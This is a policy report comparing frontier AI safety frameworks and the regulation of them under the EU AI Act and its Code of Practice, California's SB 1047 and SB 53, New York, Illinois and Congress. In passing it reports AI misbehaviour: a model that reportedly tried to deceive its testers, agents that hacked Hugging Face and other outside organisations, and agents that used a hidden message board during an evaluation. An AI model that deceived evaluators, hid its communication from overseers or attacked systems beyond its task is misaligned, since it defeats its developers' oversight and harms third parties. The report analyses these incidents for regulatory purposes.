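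### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. They assessed the twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the process. Each criterion received one of seven marks from 0% to 100%, and firm promises earned more than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the marks.

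Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a lot by using provisions that already exist.

METR's comparison of the same twelve companies looks more favourable because it records whether a policy contains an element, not how strong the element is.

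| Element | Policies that contain it, according to METR | Marks from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 8 companies scored 10% or less for expressing them in numbers |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, but 7 companies scored 10% or less |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | No company scored above 50% |
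| Full elicitation | 7 of 12 | OpenAI 90%, but 5 companies scored 0% |

Together, the two studies imply that at least five of the nine policies with capability thresholds contain almost no numbers. At least four of the nine that discuss the timing of evaluations hardly commit to a schedule. A lawmaker who required only that a framework "address" these subjects would therefore get very little from some companies.

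The marks need careful reading, because a company's practice can be better or worse than its document. OpenAI scored only 10% for describing what level of security would be enough, yet it stopped some of its work in 2026 because security was inadequate. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual place to publish them. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped G42, which came third, with its framework.

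The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic earned its 100% for a schedule based on both time and compute, but version 3.0 replaced that schedule two months later.

### What a binding rule would cure

A binding rule would most clearly help by limiting how companies rewrite their own thresholds. A law could hold a developer to the threshold in force when testing began, and require a regulator's approval before the developer weakened it for later models. Requiring approval for every edit would be a mistake, since some of Anthropic's revisions in 2026 were clarifications. Changes that tighten or clarify a threshold could take effect immediately.

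A binding rule would also address part of the competition problem. Anthropic says it will aim to follow its recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A law could give that confidence to every developer it covers. It would do less about foreign rivals, so people would still argue that a country achieves nothing by pausing alone.

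In both biology cases, the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. A regulator with the same data would have been just as uncertain, so no law can remove the need for judgement. But the law could specify in advance that uncertainty triggers the duty, and give the final decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release.

Companies found that precaution easiest to apply when they could afford it. Anthropic describes the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, and it rewrote its policy before reaching the levels it expected to cost far more. OpenAI accepted expensive delays over Astra, but they lasted weeks rather than years. The trial therefore gives lawmakers little evidence about how a company would behave if a threshold required it to stop for a long time. Under a binding rule, a company facing a long pause could no longer rewrite the policy itself, but it could lobby for an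 exemption.

Most of this evidence comes from decisions that companies chose to announce. Outsiders know much less about models that a company tested and quietly judged to be below a threshold, where a wrong judgement would do the most harm. A law could require developers to report every threshold decision to the regulator, including findings that a model needed no further safeguards.

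## How does the European Union combine a broad duty with detailed guidance?

The EU's AI Act imposes a broad duty to evaluate the most powerful models, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. A developer whose new model might help novices make biological weapons would have to deal with the Act, the code and the AI Office.

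### Which models the duty covers

The Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish early, *Article 51* adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so. The developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it must then show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This should get easier for a model of a given size as the frontier advances, because the underlying test compares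 it with the best models available.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress requires it, and can do so by a delegated act instead of a new statute. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change Article 51. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

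Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does not name a dangerous capability, a test date or a passing score. The developer in the example would know from the statute alone that it had to test its model, but not which results should worry it.

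### Tiers that the developer defines

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail. The Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Companies that sign it must assess every covered model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

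For each of the four risks, the company defines its own "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds and must be measurable. At least one must lie above what the model can already do. The company can add other measures, such as the model's propensities, and its evaluations must cover any propensities relevant to the risk. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly tried to deceive its testers, would therefore raise a problem under the Code even if it reached no new level of capability.

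The company also chooses how high to set each tier. For biological weapons, one company might set a tier at a 30% success rate for novices at a difficult laboratory step, and another at 80%. Both tiers are measurable, but the second would allow far more help to attackers. The AI Office could object that the 80% tier is not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but it could not point to a number that the company had exceeded.

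Two further requirements limit this freedom. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must apply them with a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. This margin serves the same purpose as an alert threshold, but the Code does not specify how large the margin must be. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

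A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Unclear results are therefore a reason to stop. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, though the developer is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden.

### When signatories have to test

The Code distinguishes lighter tests during development from a full assessment, in which the company identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not.

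| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It notifies the Commission of a covered model | Adopt a safety framework | Within four weeks, and at least two weeks before release |
| The model reaches a "trigger point" in development | Run lighter tests, such as automated ones | The company chooses the points and justifies them |
| It releases the model in the EU | Complete a full assessment and send the AI Office a Model Report | By the time of release |
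| It deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines the report's safety justification | Repeat the assessment and update the report | Before it releases the change |
| Something else undermines that justification | The same | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The model remains among its most capable on the market | Update the report | At least every six months |
| The framework has been in use for some time | Review whether it is adequate and whether staff followed it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt |

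Trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the compute available to the finished model or the tools it can use. This list covers nearly every schedule that companies have tried, but the Code sets no minimum frequency. A company could test each time training compute doubled or each time it rose tenfold, as long as it gave reasons.

A company can skip the six-month update in three cases: if the model has not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

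The AI Office may receive the Model Report only on the day of release, so it has no guaranteed chance to object beforehand. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the company provides an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. The public could then use the model for about three weeks before the Office saw the detailed test results behind those reasons.

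Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model may have seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement.

### What counts as a proper test

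The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This is much stricter than the definition Gipiškis and colleagues quote, which covers only accepted good practice. A signatory whose researchers have better elicitation methods than its rivals have would find it hard to justify using the common methods.

Testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, and give the model the tools that users will have. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for open-ended testing, to find abilities that nobody thought to look for. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to reveal a badly designed task, but they have a 59% chance (0.9⁵)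 of missing cheating that occurs in one run out of ten.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. To use the second exception, the company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty. Few people can do this work, so companies may often have a legitimate reason to use this exception.

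Outside evaluators have stronger rights after release. Companies must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days if they follow its disclosure policy. Under its agreement with METR, OpenAI had more control than that over the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

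The exception for similarly safe models spares companies from repeating expensive work on small variants. It requires a comparison with a "safe reference model" that the company knows well. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
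- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators or six-monthly updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

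This exception is weakest in how it treats older models, which can serve as references without having gone through the Code's full process. The company must have no reasonable grounds to think an older model unsafe, but it may lack such grounds only because it has not tested the model. The text also does not clearly stop a company from using each new variant as the reference for the next, which would move the baseline each time.

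### What a signature is worth

The Code is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers have signed it, though xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Under its own terms, the Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of meeting the Act's obligations. This is weaker than the presumption of compliance that people often say signing the Code creates, as Martino Lena (2026) does in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The AI Office could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still breached Article 55. A harmonised European standard would give companies firmer protection, because the Act attaches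 a presumption of conformity to such standards.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as one that has. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, non-signatories must demonstrate compliance "through other means", while signatories benefit from increased trust. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Code therefore remains the standard for comparison even for companies that rejected it, though they can depart from it on any point if they persuade the regulator that their alternative is adequate.

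Signing the Code also makes it riskier to exploit loopholes. Signatories accept that the AI Office will interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that split one large update into ten small ones to avoid a new assessment would have trouble defending this, even if no single update was material.

### What the AI Office has done since August

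The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out the procedure. Under the regulation's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. Without those logs, it is harder to train a later model on a secret test.

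In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Outside emergencies, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but it could count against evaluators such as METR, which gained much of their experience by working with developers.

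The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative before August, but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

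The Office soon faced a harder case in the Hugging Face break-in. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Its requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

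These cases may fall outside the Act because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. The prototype that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was never meant for the market, so the exemption fits it well.

The Code supports the opposite view, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the statute it explains. The Commission has a more promising argument about the models OpenAI had already released. A signatory must update a Model Report when it has good reason to doubt the report's safety justification, and the Code's examples of such reasons include a serious incident involving a similar model. On this argument, the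 Office could demand a new assessment of a released model because of what a similar unreleased model did. It still could not require anyone to test the unreleased model beforehand, which might have prevented the attack.

The steps reported so far are mostly requests for information, so it is still largely unclear how strictly the Commission will judge a weak threshold or a poor test. The Commission also has limited capacity. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

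### Who defines the terms, and who pays

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. The Code specifies when a developer must disclose something, but lets the developer decide what is relevant and how much to justify. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Whether this was acceptable depends on how much risk people should tolerate, which better science would not settle.

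Martino Lena also gives an example about outside testing. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The Code would not have prevented Anthropic from withholding access from the Institute, since it requires qualified independent evaluators but lets the company choose them.

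Martino Lena does not want the regulator to set fixed safety standards, because the technology moves too fast. Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public list of the points at which developers use their own judgement. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, so that the Office could compare companies and more easily spot and challenge unusual choices. This would cost little, but it would not help if all the leading companies made the same lax choice.

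In July 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, called the Code a disproportionate burden on developers. A company that spent 20 business days looking for an outside evaluator and then allowed 20 for the tests would need about eight weeks before release, while OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after its predecessor. The cost of compliance is also a heavier burden for a company that has just crossed the 10²⁵ threshold than for one with a training budget ten times as large.

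Several provisions reduce this burden. Companies can reuse assessments that are still valid, share evaluation methods and search for evaluators while training continues. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports. Most of the large signatories had already promised similar work in their own frameworks, so their added burden is mainly deadlines, outside testing and having to answer to a regulator. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes this as the Code's main benefit, because it turns high-level requirements into concrete standards.

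How concrete they are varies a good deal between the parts.

| Part | Closer to a rule or a principle | What the AI Office can check directly | What it would have to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Rule | Training compute | That a model below the line is as capable as the frontier |
| Dangers to assess | Rule | Whether the company assessed all four | That it overlooked a fifth |
| Capability tiers | Principle | Whether they are measurable and one is still unreached | That a tier is too high |
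| Tests during development | Principle | Whether the company kept to its own trigger points | That the points were too far apart |
| Assessment before release | Rule | The date | That the assessment was incomplete |
| Test methods | Principle | The time, staff and access provided | That better methods existed |
| Outside evaluators | Rule with a wide exception | Who tested the model, or how the company searched | That a qualified evaluator was available |
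| Reports to the regulator | Rule | Dates and contents | That the company should have noticed a problem sooner |
| Decision to proceed | Principle | Whether the company gave reasons | That the risk is unacceptable |

This comes close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024, with specific duties to report and abstract duties to test. Like their proposal, it depends on a regulator that can win the arguments in the last column. The Office can't do that for capability tiers until it has its own view of how much help to a novice is too much. It has begun to collect material for one. The Commission's research arm has published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. If the Office starts to measure companies' tiers against such benchmarks, the principle will become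 more like a rule without any change to the Act or the Code. Developers could then reasonably ask it to publish the benchmarks it uses.

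## What do American and Australian lawmakers require or propose?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, Congress has several bills and drafts, and Australia has a plan. All three state laws let developers set their own capability thresholds, although California's legislature once passed a bill that set one. This section compares these texts on the same five questions: whom they cover, who sets the capability threshold, when tests or reports are due, what those tests or reports must cover, and what follows a bad result.

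### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10²⁶ run cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so the effective threshold was nearer 1.4 × 10²⁶. The bill would also have covered some expensive fine-tuned versions of such models. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models but without another vote in the legislature.

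SB 1047 set a qualitative capability threshold. Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. Under a second test, the developer could not release the model or use it more widely inside the company if an "unreasonable risk" remained that it would cause or enable such a harm.

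A model that tripled a novice's chance of making a biological weapon would probably count as reasonably capable of enabling a critical harm, and its developer would have to take reasonable care to add safeguards. Whether the developer could then release the model would depend on how well the safeguards worked. The bill set no numerical threshold for either test and did not define "mass casualties". A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's safety protocol with those of others with similarly powerful models. That would put pressure on a company that lagged behind its rivals, but it would do little if the whole industry was lax.

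Before training a model, the developer had to write a protocol that included a testing procedure, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, re-evaluate its procedures every year and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 might have avoided the capability assessment because OpenAI was using it for training and evaluation, but the duties that applied before training would have covered it if it was large enough.

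For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained from scratch, those ceilings would be at least $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which matters more than a penalty when the danger comes from a model about to be released.

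Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope threshold. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment or handles sensitive data.

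Newsom's point about small models is sound, because specialised biological tools need little compute. But it is a reason to cover small models as well as large ones. His point about high-risk environments applies better to harms such as unfair lending decisions, because someone who wants a weapon needs only access to a capable model. Newsom did not discuss the bill's strongest provision, a ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk.

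### SB 53 and the developer's own threshold

California enacted SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The new law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, despite Newsom's objection to compute as a trigger, and replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue.

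AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, together with its affiliates. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. A smaller company with an equally capable model must report serious incidents and publish a few facts about each release, such as the date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to set capability thresholds.

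A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

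In setting a baseline, this definition excludes information that people can already find in similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse its model's help with a pathogen on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides similar information. SB 1047 was looser because it excluded information available from any source except a covered model, so information available from a smaller chatbot would also have been excluded.

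SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 on cyberattacks. SB 1047 covered models that gave "precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53's definition seems to exclude a model that helps a gang shut down a power grid while gang members direct each step, however much damage they do, because humans supervise the attack. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which includes removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, therefore goes further than SB 53 requires.

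The law regulates when developers report their risk assessments, but it does not set a date for any test. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with" releasing a new or substantially modified model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release. For internal use, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" it specifies. The summaries sent to the office are exempt from public-records requests, so the researchers, journalists and customers whom Bailey's case for transparency relies on will not see them.

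Only the developer's framework determines what happens after a bad evaluation result, but the law requires the developer to comply with that framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

Under this form of enforcement, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by writing vaguer thresholds. Suppose one company promises safeguards if novices reach a 30% success rate at any stage of making a weapon, and another promises them if its model "significantly helps" novices. Both companies run a trial, find a rate of 31% and release their models without safeguards. The first has plainly broken its framework and faces a penalty, while the second can argue that 31% is not significant.

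SB 53 also lets the developer change a threshold. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, and the text does not require it to wait before relying on the new version. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before first applying it in May 2025. SB 53 would have allowed this, and Anthropic could have published its justification after releasing the model.

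### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York's law originally differed from California's but was amended to resemble it closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, an accompanying memorandum stated that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to changes, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

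The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's figures for compute and revenue and its definition of catastrophic risk. It is more specific about paperwork, but developers still choose their own thresholds. A few differences in wording could nevertheless matter:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California asks how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator could use those two words to reject a framework that mentions thresholds without stating any.
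- A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The covered developers pay its costs, which should make it easier to hire staff.

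The office's power to make rules is the most important of these differences, because the office could, without a new statute, require developers to report their elicitation budgets or the attempts they excluded. It would have a weaker legal basis for setting a capability threshold, since the additional requirements the Act mentions all concern reporting and publication.

New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

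Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows the California text, including the clause on thresholds, but it shares two of New York's stricter rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule for internal-use summaries. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. This delay should make little practical difference, because the same companies already need a framework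 in California. Annual audits also begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and reports, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. If a framework sets its biological threshold at an 80% success rate for novices, the auditor can confirm that the company tested for it and followed its own procedure. The text does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% is too high, so an honest audit could find no violations even if the model is dangerous.

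Even so, audits should make it harder for a developer to quietly ignore its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require it to read them on site and limit note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules remove part of the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues identified, though the developer still chooses the next year's auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

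Like New York, Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, but a critical audit report leads to a penalty only if it reveals a violation, such as a failure to follow the framework.

### Which incidents a developer must report

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no transparency report was due because OpenAI never meant to release the main model. The quarterly summary covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that has not made an assessment has little to send.

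The duty to report incidents is of limited use here. In all three states, a break-in that neither hurts anyone nor does catastrophic damage counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The July agents used a hidden message board during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the board was not deception, or that an evaluation without safeguards invites this kind of behaviour. The state could reply that OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not to test whether agents would deceive the company.

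SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, or if technical controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone was deceived.

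### Coverage and detail in the Carnegie study

Officials could narrow some of these gaps through the way they implement the laws. In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then check their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

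Singer and colleagues say that two of the first questions California has to settle are which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. They expect the answers to shape how the state manages risk for years. Their summary recommends a stronger system for evaluating models, adequate reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own research. It does not prescribe a compute or revenue figure, or a minimum level of detail.

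Their reasoning does favour detailed frameworks, because nobody can verify a vague promise. SB 1047 offers usable wording, since it required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. If California applied that standard to thresholds, a company could still choose its own threshold, but it would have to state it as a number or an equally checkable result. The objection is that precise promises expose a company to penalties for small errors. A regulator could address this by treating errors that a company promptly corrects and discloses more leniently than breaches it conceals.

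The same reasoning applies to which developers the law covers. If the law exists to gather evidence, leaving out a small developer with a frontier model loses the evidence that developer could supply. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are close to the three criteria that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The legislature has to make any change, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency update the compute figures by regulation.

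One of the study's authors has since joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic, one of those companies.

### What Congress is considering

The federal proposals differ most in who would evaluate the models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would assign this to the government, through an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" set up by the Secretary of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers whose systems "cross a defined compute threshold" would have to participate and submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

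Federal testers wouldn't benefit from a low score, as developers do, and could use intelligence about real attackers that companies don't have. But Epoch AI's projections imply almost 60 new models above 10²⁶ operations each year between 2027 and 2030. If the bill set its threshold there, and each model took the 25 days that OpenAI needed to reach its conclusion about Astra, about four teams would have to test every day of the year. A test required only for models that go on the market would also miss any model that a company kept for its own use.

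The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its first title covers frontier AI, including transparency and independent verification. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Models would change less between these audits than under Illinois's annual schedule.

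The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed this provision before 2028, it could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

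Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes it as part of the same broader framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using more than 10²⁶ operations", including any later substantial modification. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the duties depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments.

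PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, an independent summary, adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the state laws gives an official this power. Its reach would depend largely on the meaning of "imminent". A model that escapes its developer's control, or whose weights someone has just stolen, could meet that standard. A trial showing that a model triples novices' success with a pathogen probably could not, because an attacker might need months or years to use the help. If so, the power would suit emergencies better than the ordinary case in which a model crosses a capability threshold before release.

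Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, pushed in August for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

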